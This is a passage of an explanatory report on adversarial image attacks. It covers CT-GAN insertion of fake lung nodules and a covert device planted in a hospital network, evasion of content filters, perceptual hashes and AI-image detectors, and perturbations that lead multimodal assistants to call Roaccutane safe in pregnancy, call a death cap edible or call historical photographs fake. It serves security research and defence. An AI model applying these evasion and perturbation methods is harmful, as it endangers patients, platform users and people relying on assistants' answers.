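Security weaknesses keep appearing in medical image archives. Yesil Science's *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (2026) reported in November that the US FDA had recalled IntelePACS, a widely used imaging product, because of a critical security flaw.

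The CybelAngel investigators showed that strangers could view and copy files, but not that they could replace them. To alter a scan, an attacker needs permission to write to the archive or a flaw that allows it. Mirsky and colleagues cite a researcher at the security company McAfee who showed that some web portals let outsiders modify scans.

### CT-GAN and the hospital test

Mirsky and colleagues built software that automatically adds lung nodules to CT scans or removes them. It cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle and uses one of two image generators to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. They trained one generator on nodules at least 10 mm across, which may be cancerous, and the other on harmless ones under 3 mm. The software then adds noise to hide the blur and pastes the cube back. Each generator took 26 hours to train on one graphics card, using a public collection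 of 888 scans. Altering a new scan takes milliseconds.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that Mirsky and colleagues had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and found no cancer in 94% of those whose nodules the software had removed. After the researchers explained the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans and still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules and 87% of those with removed ones. The last two percentages are rough estimates because they represent only 9 and 13 of 15 readings.

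The paper also gives higher success rates, of 99.2% and 95.8% before the warning and 70% and 90% after it. These figures would fit if a lung cancer detection program were counted as a fourth reader that was wrong every time. The program had won a $1 million competition in 2017, and the paper reports that the attack fooled it completely. But the detailed results show that it still found cancer in four of 30 patients after CT-GAN had removed the cancer from their scans. Because CT-GAN changed what the scans showed, the program's errors are not evidence about perturbations.

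The researchers also tried a cruder method, automatically pasting real nodules from other patients into ten scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes, but also wrongly suspected three of ten genuine scans. The generator was therefore needed to deceive people.

With a hospital's permission, the team also tested whether an intruder could reach its scans. They waited at night until cleaning staff opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap pocket-sized computer, between the CT scanner's workstation and the archive. They had attached a 3D-printed copy of the scanner manufacturer's logo to the device to make it less conspicuous. They installed the device and hid it under a floor panel in 30 seconds, and could control it from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

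The team scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the files, which crossed the network in readable form. The connection to the archive was supposed to be encrypted, but its contents were readable too. Within ten minutes the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

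Schneier (2019) responded in *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery* that he doubted the device industry had considered data integrity at all. This was a little harsh, because DICOM files could already carry digital signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use them.

This was only one hospital, and some hospitals have probably improved their networks since 2019. But someone with the same access could have altered a real patient's scan. CT-GAN needed no information about the hospital's AI, but an attacker adding a perturbation instead of a nodule would have needed a copy of that AI or a similar model.

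### Why an attacker might choose something else

Criminals who break into healthcare networks already have a profitable business in ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports that the Rhysida group demanded about $1.15 million from a Tennessee hospital, though it is unclear whether anyone paid. The group's average demand in 2025 was $1.2 million. Ransomware doesn't depend on which AI a hospital uses, and the victim knows at once that someone wants money.

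According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), the FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at healthcare organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector. The research company Comparitech, using a narrower count, found 134 confirmed ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers that year. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe that successful attacks on radiology departments had increased exponentially since 2000, but that nobody had published data on them.

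Individual cases show what attackers have done at organisations that handle scans:

- The Swiss radiology network Groupe 3R had to reschedule or redirect some examinations after a ransomware attack on 30 April 2026, according to Blick's *Le Groupe romand 3R de radiologie victime d'une cyberattaque*. Thieves had taken patient data from the same network a year earlier.
- Intruders removed files from a Florida company's network in February 2025, according to Vital Imaging's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026).
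- A ransomware group claimed to have 655 gigabytes of data from Radia, a radiology group in Washington state. The claim appears in Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a notice from a law firm looking for clients, and Radia had not confirmed it.
- An outage at a Missouri hospital disrupted records, transfers of scans and the routing of emergency patients, according to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026). The hospital had not confirmed that ransomware was the cause.

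These accounts describe theft and disruption, and none mentions an altered scan. Alterations could still happen without being reported, because a secretly altered scan would be much harder to notice than a locked computer. But the accounts show that intruders can make money, or try to, without altering scans.

An intruder who wants to harm a particular patient also has simpler options. The doctor who ordered the scan may read only the report, so changing "mass" to "no mass" there could be enough. Swapping the scan file might work if nobody compares it with the patient's earlier scans. If a radiologist will examine the images, the intruder needs something like CT-GAN, because a perturbation leaves the tumour visible. Mirsky and colleagues also imagined a gang that secretly alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. Perturbations would make this threat much weaker, since radiologists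 could still read every image correctly.

Submitters have a stronger reason to use perturbations, but only if the software's answer largely decides the payment or the trial result and someone checks images well enough to catch swapped images and painted lesions. The submitter must also know enough about the software to build a useful surrogate. Drug trials might meet these conditions. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, a regulator uses an algorithm to compare scans from before and after treatment, and the company adds noise only to the later ones. Anyone who then inspects the scans sees the right patients with their real anatomy.

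Even then, the altered files remain and can be checked later. If a regulator ran them through a second model of a different design, the perturbation might not work on the second model, in which case the two models would disagree. A doctor who can see the software's answer could more easily keep photographing the mole from different angles until the software gives the desired answer, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary care.

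### From laboratory success to practical success

The following figures are invented. Suppose that a perturbation survives the hospital's or insurer's image processing 80% of the time, transfers to the target model 40% of the time and escapes human correction 50% of the time. The chance that all three happen is

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.16, or 16%.

Each figure must apply only to the cases that passed the earlier steps. The 50%, for example, must be the share of wrong AI answers that people fail to correct after a perturbation has survived processing and fooled the model. If no one reviews the claim, that share is 100% and the result doubles to 32%.

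Of the three factors, researchers have measured only transfer in any detail. Bortsova and colleagues reported how far transferred attacks lowered AUC, which does not translate directly into the share of images on which an attack would work. Their results ranged from total failure of the target model to almost no effect, depending on how closely the surrogate matched it. They also counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas a fraudster usually needs a specific one, and they did not test survival. Human correction is the least certain factor because neither Zhou and colleagues nor Mirsky and colleagues tested whether radiologists would overrule an AI that misread an image that looked unchanged.

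Nor can anyone simply take the best figure for each factor from a different study and multiply them, because all three depend on the strength of the perturbation. In one of Bortsova and colleagues' tests, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.06 made an iterated attack lower the target's AUC on retinal photographs to 0.34 instead of 0.72. On X-rays, AUC fell to 0.45 instead of 0.65. But the changes to X-rays were already visible at 0.02. A stronger perturbation is likely to survive processing and transfer more often, but people are also more likely to notice it. With more invented figures:

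| Perturbation | Survives processing | Transfers | Escapes correction | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 20% | 90% | 11% |
| Medium | 80% | 40% | 50% | 16% |
| Strong | 95% | 70% | 20% | 13% |

Multiplying the highest figure in each column would give 60%, which no single perturbation in the table comes close to.

The choice of cases can instead raise the attacker's success rate. Suppose half of all images are borderline, and perturbations of these transfer 70% of the time and escape correction 90% of the time. For clear cases, both figures are 10%. The averages are still 40% and 50%, but overall success rises from 16% to about 26%, because the model is easiest to fool on the same images where people are least likely to object. An attacker who perturbs only borderline images succeeds 50% of the time.

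An intruder also has to reach the image. If the chance of finding the right scan in time is 5%, the original 16% falls to 0.8%. A submitter avoids this step but risks being caught over many claims. With the original figures, a reviewer corrects the software in 16% of a submitter's claims. If one in ten of those corrections leads to an investigation, the risk is 1.6% per claim, but the chance of at least one investigation over 100 claims is about 80%.

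## Altered images and online content filters

Anyone who uploads a picture to a social network can alter it first, just as a clinic can alter an image before sending it to an insurer. If a filter blocks the picture, the uploader can often try again from another account. Platforms receive too many images for people to check each one, so software usually makes the first decision.

### Three kinds of filter and two kinds of error

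Many content filters are classifiers like those in the medical studies, but their labels are forbidden categories such as nudity or violence. If an image scores above a threshold for any category, the platform blocks it or sends it to a human moderator.

Perceptual hashing finds copies of images that a platform has already identified. Software reduces each image to a short string of bits, called a hash, so that images that look alike get similar hashes. It then calculates the share of bits that differ between a new upload's hash and that of each known image, and reports a match if the share is within a set limit. Security researchers mostly set this limit between 0.1 and 0.4, according to Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) in *It's Not What It Looks Like*.

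Detectors of AI-generated images use faint traces that image generators leave in the pixels to estimate where a picture came from, regardless of what it shows.

| Filter | A banned image gets through when | The platform removes a permitted image when |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Its score for the forbidden category is too low | An innocent picture, for example of athletes, gets a high score |
| Perceptual hash | A copy of a known image gets a very different hash | An unrelated image gets a similar hash |
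| AI-image detector | A generated image gets a low score | A real photograph gets a high score |

Moving the threshold makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common. In an idealised 64-bit hash, every bit is as unpredictable as a coin toss. With a threshold of 0.1, two unrelated images would match about once in 200 billion comparisons, but a copy would go undetected if seven of its bits changed. With a threshold of 0.4, a copy would go undetected only if at least 26 bits changed, but unrelated images would match in about one comparison in 20.

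Classifiers face a similar problem because banned images are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million uploads break the rules, and that a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would flag 900 banned images and 9,990 permitted ones. Lowering the threshold to catch more altered images would increase the number of permitted images flagged.

### What advertisers posted on two Chinese platforms

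*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest study of how people get images past filters in practice. To find explicit adverts altered to evade detection, the researchers collected 4,042,698 images between March and August 2018 from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. Both sites prohibit explicit images, but advertisers still used them to promote pornography, gambling and other illicit products.

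Their software, Malèna, searched in four steps:

1. It kept only images that contained text or a QR code, because an advert has to tell viewers how to reach the seller.
2. It found and outlined the people in each image.
3. A classifier that the researchers had trained examined each person separately. An advertiser who obscures every explicit part of a picture loses the audience, so some part usually stays clear enough to recognise.
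4. It ran four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, on the images flagged in step 3, and kept those that got past at least one of them.

This left 4,353 images, or about one in 930. Of these, 35.6% got past all four detectors. Each detector caught between 28.5% and 39.7%.

These percentages exaggerate how often the detectors failed on altered pornography, because step 4 discarded every altered image that all four detectors caught. With another 4,353 such images, the share that got past all four would have been 17.8%. The collection method may also have exaggerated the failure rate, since the researchers could not collect images that the platforms' filters had already blocked.

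The figures also don't show that the alterations caused the failures, because the detectors might have missed some of the original pictures too. But a separate test suggests that the alterations contributed, since the Google and Yahoo detectors became less reliable when Yuan and colleagues made similar changes to 250 ordinary pornographic images.

To test Malèna, the researchers labelled 500 images by hand, half of which were altered adverts. Malèna flagged 233 images, 212 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were altered adverts, was 91%. Its recall, the share of the 250 altered adverts that it flagged, was 85%.

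These figures are hard to apply to the full collection. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other images in the test, or 8.4%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 of the four million images, but it flagged only 4,353 in total. The test images were therefore probably much harder to judge than typical uploads, and precision on the full collection could have been higher or lower than 91%. The researchers call their finds "confirmed", which suggests somebody checked them.

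Advertisers had visibly altered the images by adding noise, blurring them, changing their colours or placing stickers over parts of the body. The researchers also looked for images that got past all four detectors with almost invisible changes, as a successful adversarial perturbation might, and found none. To test whether Malèna could have found such images, they computed 200 perturbations against Yahoo's public model. Yahoo's model missed all 200, while Malèna flagged 196.

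This is good evidence that perturbations were rare in these adverts, though the search could have missed some. If an advertiser computed a perturbation against Baidu's filter alone and it did not transfer to the other three detectors, the researchers would not have counted it, because they were looking for images that got past all four.

A smaller search on Twitter found six altered adverts among 80,000 images from popular tweets, or about one in 13,000. Yuan and colleagues thought the practice was more common in China because strict rules there gave advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted altered adverts, but most of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

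All these rates describe 2018. The detectors have changed since then, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count from live platforms.

### Why the advertisers did not hide their changes

These advertisers had no reason to make their changes hard to notice, as the definition of an adversarial perturbation requires. Their viewers wanted to see the picture and did not mind noise as long as they could tell what it showed. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, make the same point about people who post content that breaks platform rules.

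Keeping a change invisible can make it harder to get an image past a filter but never easier, because a sender who is free to make visible changes can also make invisible ones. Blurring a picture takes only an image editor, while computing a perturbation requires access to the filter or a surrogate model. Visible changes are also easy to produce in bulk. The largest campaign that Yuan and colleagues found on Tieba used 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were variants of a single picture.

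Visible changes can make an advert less appealing and easier for human moderators to spot, and platforms can train their classifiers on examples. If classifiers became good at recognising adverts despite these changes, some senders might find adversarial perturbations worth the effort.

### Tests of visible obfuscation since 2019

Stimberg and colleagues, a team at Google, tested how well classifiers work on visibly obfuscated images. They created 22 kinds of obfuscation, similar to those they had seen people use against Google's image filters, and applied them to everyday photographs. The classifiers sorted the photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dogs and birds. The researchers made each kind of obfuscation as damaging as they could while keeping at least 48 of 50 sample images recognisable to people.

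They reserved three of the 22 kinds of alteration for the main test. A model got credit for a photograph only if it recognised all three altered versions, because a real sender can try several tricks and needs only one to work. Under this rule, a model that was right 80% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would score only 51%.

Among existing models of the same type, larger ones usually did better. When the researchers trained models on 19 of the 22 kinds of obfuscation, even small models became accurate on those 19, but they improved much less on the other three. Some large models trained on none of the 22 kinds did better than a smaller model trained on 19. A platform that trains its filter only on the kinds of obfuscation it has already caught may therefore remain vulnerable to new ones.

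Adversarial training, a common defence against perturbations in which a model learns from perturbed images, made models worse at recognising visibly obfuscated images. Training on obfuscated images did not protect models against perturbations, so a platform has to test its filter against both kinds of alteration.

Stimberg and colleagues also write that offenders manipulate images in this way "daily and at scale". They cite the study of Tieba and Weibo for this, so the claim does not add a newer measurement. Their observations at Google are separate evidence that the practice exists, but they give no counts.

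A more recent laboratory test found that commercial filters still have this weakness. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, submitted 1,000 pornographic images to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, which flagged 91% to 98.5% of them. They then made simple visible changes to the flagged images, without using information about how the services worked. The simplest changes got 0.8% to 44% of these images through, depending on the change and the service. A stronger change that still left the pictures moderately similar to the originals got 30% to 46% past each service.

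Alecci and colleagues counted only images that a service had flagged before alteration, so their figures isolate the effect of the alteration better than those from the 2018 field study. But they measured similarity with a formula instead of asking viewers, and the stronger changes might deter the people an advertiser wants to reach. They also didn't test whether the same changes would make a service block permitted images. Platforms may combine these services with other checks, so the percentages don't estimate how much banned material reaches users.

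People who expect a text filter to block an insult can also post a screenshot of it instead, often with some visual interference. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets out 21 rules for generating such images, based on 5,000 toxic items from Twitter, Instagram, Weibo and Tieba. Like the abusive messages hidden in crowd scenes, these images count as visible obfuscation rather than embedded text. The 5,000 items were a source of examples for testing filters and don't show how common the practice is.

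In June 2026, Yang, Malloy and colleagues reported an even larger gap between people and software in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*. They hid abusive phrases in harmless text by changing its layout and appearance. More than 86% of the people in their study recognised the abuse, while the 13 moderation systems they tested detected less than 1% of it. These systems process text as a sequence of characters, so they can miss a phrase that stands out on the page.

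The study is about text moderation, so its figures don't show how well filters for photographs work. The attacker could also submit up to three versions of each message and stop when one got through, which makes the detection rate lower than it would be for a single attempt. But like the advertisers on Tieba, the sender succeeds only if people notice what the software misses.

### Hiding a copy from image search

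Some senders need people to see nothing wrong with an image. Hao and colleagues describe a photograph of Stacey Abrams, then a candidate for governor of Georgia, with an activist. Somebody added the word "Communist" to a campaign sign in the picture, and the edited version spread widely online. Anyone who doubted it could find the original with Google's image search and see what had changed. Visible noise might have made people suspicious, so someone spreading the fake would have reason to prefer an invisible change.

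Hao and colleagues computed such changes with a method that moves a picture's hash away from the original's while keeping the two pictures similar according to a model of human perception. When they applied it to the edited photograph, the original no longer appeared among Google's top results. They added this perturbation themselves and do not report that whoever made the fake had used one.

The researchers could not see how the search engines computed their hashes, so they developed the attack using their own hashing program and relied on it also working against the search engines. In tests on live services, the attack removed all relevant images from the first page of results every time on TinEye and Bing, and 64% of the time on Google. After the attack, unrelated pictures made up 66% of the results from Google and 90% of those from Yandex, a Russian search engine.

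These tests used search engines in 2021, so the percentages do not apply directly to platforms that block known images today. The attack counts as a success if a relevant image drops to the second page of search results. A platform's filter instead checks whether an upload is close enough to any image on its list, perhaps with a different kind of hash and a different limit.

An attacker could also try to get a platform to remove a permitted picture by making it match a banned one. Hao and colleagues had the opposite aim. The unrelated results on Google and Yandex do not show that an attacker could choose which image to match.

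### Getting past detectors of AI-generated images

A person who presents an AI-generated picture as a photograph also has a reason to keep any changes invisible. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024), Mavali, Ricker and colleagues from the German security centre CISPA and Ruhr University Bochum tested whether perturbations could defeat detectors of such pictures. They attacked four research detectors and a commercial one, HIVE. They later updated the study, which appeared at a security conference in July 2026.

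In the strongest attack on the research detectors, the researchers computed each perturbation on three of the four detectors and tested it on the remaining one. They then simulated uploading the images to social media, without using an actual platform. Moderate processing shrank and compressed the image, and heavy processing did more of both and added blur and noise. The table gives AUC averaged over the four detectors; guessing would score 0.5.

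| Processing | Stable Diffusion 1.4 test, no attack | With attack | GPT-4o test, no attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Moderate | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Heavy | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Moderate processing barely weakened the attack. Heavy processing weakened it much more, but also made the detectors unreliable even without an attack. In the Stable Diffusion test, the attack lowered AUC by 0.94 without processing and by 0.23 after heavy processing. The effect on a real platform would depend on how much the platform compresses and resizes images.

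The results without processing also seem worse than most deceivers could cause, because the researchers perturbed both generated pictures to look real and real photographs to look fake. Both changes lower AUC, but someone who posts a fake usually has no control over the real photographs that other people upload.

Before the attack, HIVE was much more accurate than the research detectors, misclassifying 1% of real photographs and 4% of generated pictures. After an attack with the larger of two perturbation budgets, it misclassified 48% of the real photographs as fake but only 16% of the generated pictures as real. The sample was small, apparently about 100 images of each kind, but the difference between these two error rates is too large to be due to chance.

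Mavali and colleagues suggest that the perturbations leave traces like those of image generators. If so, ordinary noise might have a similar effect. Comparing the perturbations with random noise of the same size would help settle whether it does.

In this test, perturbations were much more effective at making the detector label a real photograph as fake than at making it label a fake one as real. Someone embarrassed by a genuine picture could circulate a perturbed copy and cite the detector's result as evidence that the picture is fake. This would work only while people relied on that copy, because HIVE would probably identify the original file correctly. HIVE has confirmed the findings and is working with the researchers to improve its system, so its current version may do better.

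### The "slightly altered" images on X

In August 2026, reports spread about slightly altered, non-consensual images of women on X. The reports originated with *Subtlefakes* (Maiberg, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media. The article describes synthetic images that mislead people, although the headline's phrase "slightly altered" could suggest adversarial perturbations. In some, AI has edited a real photograph of a celebrity on a red carpet to make her dress more revealing or change the shape of her body. Others are entirely AI-generated, such as selfies that appear to have been taken in a gym.

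The alterations are smaller than those in earlier sexual deepfakes, which often put a famous face on a pornographic scene that few viewers would believe. Maiberg, who regularly reports on AI-generated images, doubts he would notice the new ones while scrolling. He found many accounts posting them, with millions of views in total, but he did not measure how common such posts are. He thinks the accounts usually do it for money, because X pays verified accounts whose posts attract enough views.

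People who post these images may not need to evade a filter. A nudity classifier could correctly label a picture as containing no nudity, and a perceptual hash might only match it to a harmless original. An AI-image detector might flag the generated selfies, but the red-carpet pictures began as real photographs. Mavali and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether an AI-edited photograph counts as AI-generated.

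## AI assistants that explain images to their users

People now ask AI assistants whether a photograph is genuine, whether a medicine is safe or which of two watches to buy. An attacker who wants to change the answer has to fool the assistant without alerting the user, who sees the same picture. Visible noise might make the user distrust both the image and the answer, whereas the advertisers on Tieba could use obvious noise and stickers because their viewers did not mind.

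In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations become useful to attackers when users trust an AI assistant to explain images. They think critics were reasonable to ask what practical harm perturbations did, since stickers or unusual images often achieve the same result without having to be hidden. With a trusted assistant, hiding the change helps the attacker because the user sees the original picture, the model in effect processes a different one, and the user takes the answer as a judgement on the original. The researchers call this "AI authority laundering" because the attacker's falsehood reaches the user as the assistant's honest opinion.

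In such an attack, the model answers truthfully and helpfully, but about a different image from the one the user sees. Training it to be truthful and to refuse harmful requests therefore does not help. The attack even depends on that training, because users would not rely on an assistant known to be dishonest.

The argument applies only when the attacker supplies the image, for example in a social media post or a shop listing. A patient who photographs their own medicine and uploads the picture directly gives an attacker little chance to alter it.

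### An attacker who chooses what each party sees

Zhang and colleagues work out which falsehoods are possible by imagining an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives, which they call the "perception oracle". This attacker chooses one picture for the user and another for the model, and in some settings also chooses the question. The model then answers honestly about its own picture. A real perturbation only approximates this substitution, so the idealised attacker could achieve anything that a real perturbation can.

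Even the idealised attacker cannot make an assistant state every falsehood. Suppose someone wants Grok, the assistant built into X, to say that Elon Musk has died. The user sees a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, while the model receives a photograph of Musk. If the user asks who died today, Grok rejects the story because it finds no support for it in the current news it has access to, and no picture would make "Elon Musk" an honest answer.

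The attack works if the attacker can choose a vaguer question. When asked "who is it?", Grok names Musk, which is correct for the photograph it has in effect received. People who read this answer beneath the headline may conclude that Musk is dead, although Grok never said anyone had died. The attacker could post the picture on X and then ask Grok the question publicly.

The study's other examples need less context. In each of these, a single honest answer about the wrong object is enough to mislead.

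| What the user sees | What the perturbation imitates | What the assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects | Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women | Safe in pregnancy |
| Tylenol, a common painkiller | Roaccutane | Not safe in pregnancy |
| A death cap, a deadly mushroom | An edible oyster mushroom | Safe to eat |
| A pufferfish, which can be lethal | A rockfish, which is edible | Good to cook, with a recipe |
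| A $50 watch next to a $440 one | A $10,000 Rolex | Buy the $50 watch |

### Famous photographs and famous faces

Zhang and colleagues tested whether assistants would deny real events, using eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the selection of prisoners at Auschwitz. They perturbed each photograph towards the words "fake news", with their usual limit of 8/255. They asked each of six models five times whether each picture was authentic, for 40 answers per model. Another AI model counted how many of these answers called the event fake.

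The table also breaks down by model the results for the 90 altered portraits of ten public figures.

| Model | Historical photographs called fake | Portraits: intended wrong person named | Portraits: right person not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Declines to identify people | Declines to identify people |
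| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Declines to identify people | Declines to identify people |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

According to the paper, every model except Claude failed in most cases, but Qwen failed in 19 of 40, just under half. For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong answer at least once in five attempts. Eight photographs is a small sample, even with five attempts at each.

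The results table for these photographs gives no rate for the unaltered versions. This gap may not matter much, because assistants probably accept a famous picture of the Moon landing as authentic nearly every time. A more serious problem is that "fake" was partly the right answer, because the pictures had been altered. ChatGPT replied that the Moon landing image "appears altered / synthetic rather than an authentic photo". In a separate test, models that were shown an original beside its perturbed copy could identify the manipulated one by its noise. They may also have detected the noise in the historical photographs, rather than responding to the words "fake news".

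Perturbing the same photographs towards a neutral phrase would help distinguish these explanations. If the models still labelled them "fake", ordinary noise might work as well, and an attacker would not need to compute a targeted perturbation. The commercial detector HIVE also labelled many perturbed real photographs as fake. Whatever the cause, a user who asks whether the event happened gets a false answer.

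The portraits are better evidence that an attacker can choose the answer, because noise alone does not steer a model toward one particular person. Since the models could have named anyone, even the lowest rate, 22.2%, is far too high to come from guessing. Success also varied with the pair of faces and was lowest, at 23%, when a man's portrait imitated a woman's, but ten people are too few to say much about which features matter.

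GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were missing from the portrait test because they refuse to identify people, but they did not refuse consistently. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a screenshot of a *New York Times* article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki to imitate a picture of Musk. Both models identified Musk as the article's subject in every attempt, although the text named Ahn. They had declined to name anyone in a similar test with an article about an arrest for drug dealing. The researchers suggest that the criminal context, not just the face, prompted the earlier refusals.

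### Medicines and food

The most dangerous error in the study concerned Roaccutane. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a photograph of the drug's packaging so that models would mistake it for Natalben, then asked six models whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Five of them called it safe in each of five attempts. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised Roaccutane and gave the correct warning.

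All 25 wrong answers came from the same altered photograph, so they show that the error was repeatable but not how many other medicines an attacker could disguise. The attack also needed the larger budget of 32/255, about an eighth of the full brightness range. A change of that size is easier to see, and it leaves the name on the packet, so a user who knows the drug or looks up the name could catch the mistake.

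Pictures of food often contain no text for the model to read. In the mushroom example, someone posts a picture of a death cap, describes making soup from such mushrooms and recommends that others do the same. Another user asks Grok to confirm the advice, and Grok does. The danger is that readers will then look for mushrooms like the one in the picture. This example and the pufferfish one are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds. It is also less clear who would gain from such an attack than from a fraudulent shop listing.

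*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents that remember earlier conversations. In one scenario, a user sends a photograph of food and asks whether it is safe given their allergies. The perturbation makes the agent describe something else, with the aim of planting a false memory that could also affect later conversations.

### Search results and shopping advice

A user who doubts an assistant's answer might check the picture with a reverse image search. Zhang and colleagues found that the same perturbation can also mislead the search engine. When they submitted a picture of Donald Trump perturbed to imitate Musk, Google returned results about Musk. Hao and colleagues had pushed relevant images out of search results in 2021, but this example also steered the search towards a person the attacker had chosen. The attack still worked with a screenshot of the altered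 picture, so it does not depend on the user having the original file.

Online sellers have a clear motive to use perturbations, and they already control their product photographs. In the watch test, every model first recommended the $440 watch, then switched to the $50 one after the researchers perturbed its picture. The researchers also edited a screenshot of Amazon search results for smart watches, replacing one product's picture with a picture of a toy watch made of sweets, perturbed to imitate an Apple Watch. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in assistant, recommended the toy and described it as "more premium" than its competitors.

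The test used an edited screenshot, not a live shop listing, where Atlas could also have read product descriptions and customer reviews. If a dishonest seller posted a photograph of a better watch, customers could easily prove fraud. A perturbed photograph still shows the product the seller delivers, so the manipulation is easier to deny.

Perturbations could also harm a competitor. All six models preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung, but most chose the Samsung once the researchers had perturbed the Apple picture. The attack needed a budget of only 4/255, at which almost no portrait attack succeeded. A two-way choice is probably easier to reverse than an identification, because the attacker only has to make one product look worse. But sellers do not normally control competitors' pictures, so promoting their own products would be much more practical.

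The researchers also tested content moderation, where most of their perturbed images got past the safety checks of commercial nudity filters and image generators.

### What limits these attacks

Zhang and colleagues chose suitable pairs of pictures by hand. They say they wanted to illustrate the range of possible outcomes and did not report only successes. They call their success rates "strict lower bounds", because an attacker could test many versions on a private account and post only one that works. That is reasonable if the attacker can choose among many pictures and lies, but one who needs a particular photograph to support a particular lie might do worse than these rates suggest.

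Text in an image often defeats the attack. When the researchers perturbed only the photographs in their news screenshots, the attack failed against every model. It worked when they perturbed the whole screenshot, but still failed if the user asked what the article said about the person, because this question directed the model to the text.

Long answers can also expose the substitution. Grok recommended worn-out, unbranded shoes and praised their "Air Jordan styling", which would puzzle anyone looking at the picture. When the researchers asked an open question about the perturbed Tylenol packet, Grok's explanation mentioned Roaccutane. They could prevent this by telling Grok to answer in one sentence. Some of their main examples include similar instructions, such as a request for just "the bottom line". Attackers can add such an instruction only if they ask the question themselves, not if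 they wait for strangers to ask it.

Even at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, the perturbations also tend to leave traces that people can notice in high-resolution images. The researchers reply that the attack can still do harm if it fools only some of the people who see it. This argument is more convincing for a rumour or a shop listing, which many people see, than for an attempt to deceive one chosen person.

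### Tests on newer assistants

Companies have replaced most of the models in the May study, but later versions remain vulnerable. In August 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* tested the attack on 1,000 pairs of photographs, with each model prompted for a short description. An AI judge counted the attack as successful when the description of the altered picture was similar enough to the description of the target. The attack succeeded on 61.4% of pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

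*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models in a similar way. The attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol, 72.1% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.7% against Gemini 4 Argon. With another collection of photographs, ObjectNet, the rates fell to 17.3%, 49.6% and 36.1%. Because the choice of pictures makes such a large difference, and because the two studies used different attacks and AI judges, the lower rates for the newest GPT and Gemini models do not prove that these are more robust than their predecessors.

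Both teams used a budget of 16/255 for these tests, twice the usual budget in the May study. When Shahgir and colleagues halved it to 8/255, the average success rate on six public models fell from 69.0% to 25.4%. They did not report the same comparison for the three commercial models. If those models are equally sensitive to the budget, an attacker who wants a barely visible change would fail much more often than in the main results.

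*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows caption attacks working in the ordinary browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, not only through developer interfaces. But a successful attack may not deceive the user. In another of the paper's examples, three models describe a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants, and a user who can see the pizza would know at once that something was wrong. To deceive people, an attacker needs a believable substitution, such as one mushroom for another, and the pairs in the caption tests were not chosen for this.

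These caption rates do not measure how often an assistant will mislead a user who asks whether something is true or safe, which is the question the May study raised. The models' ranking also changes with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the historical photographs, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 was the easiest of the three newest commercial models to fool with captions. A company could not judge from a caption test alone how reliably its assistant checks facts.

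### How often people ask

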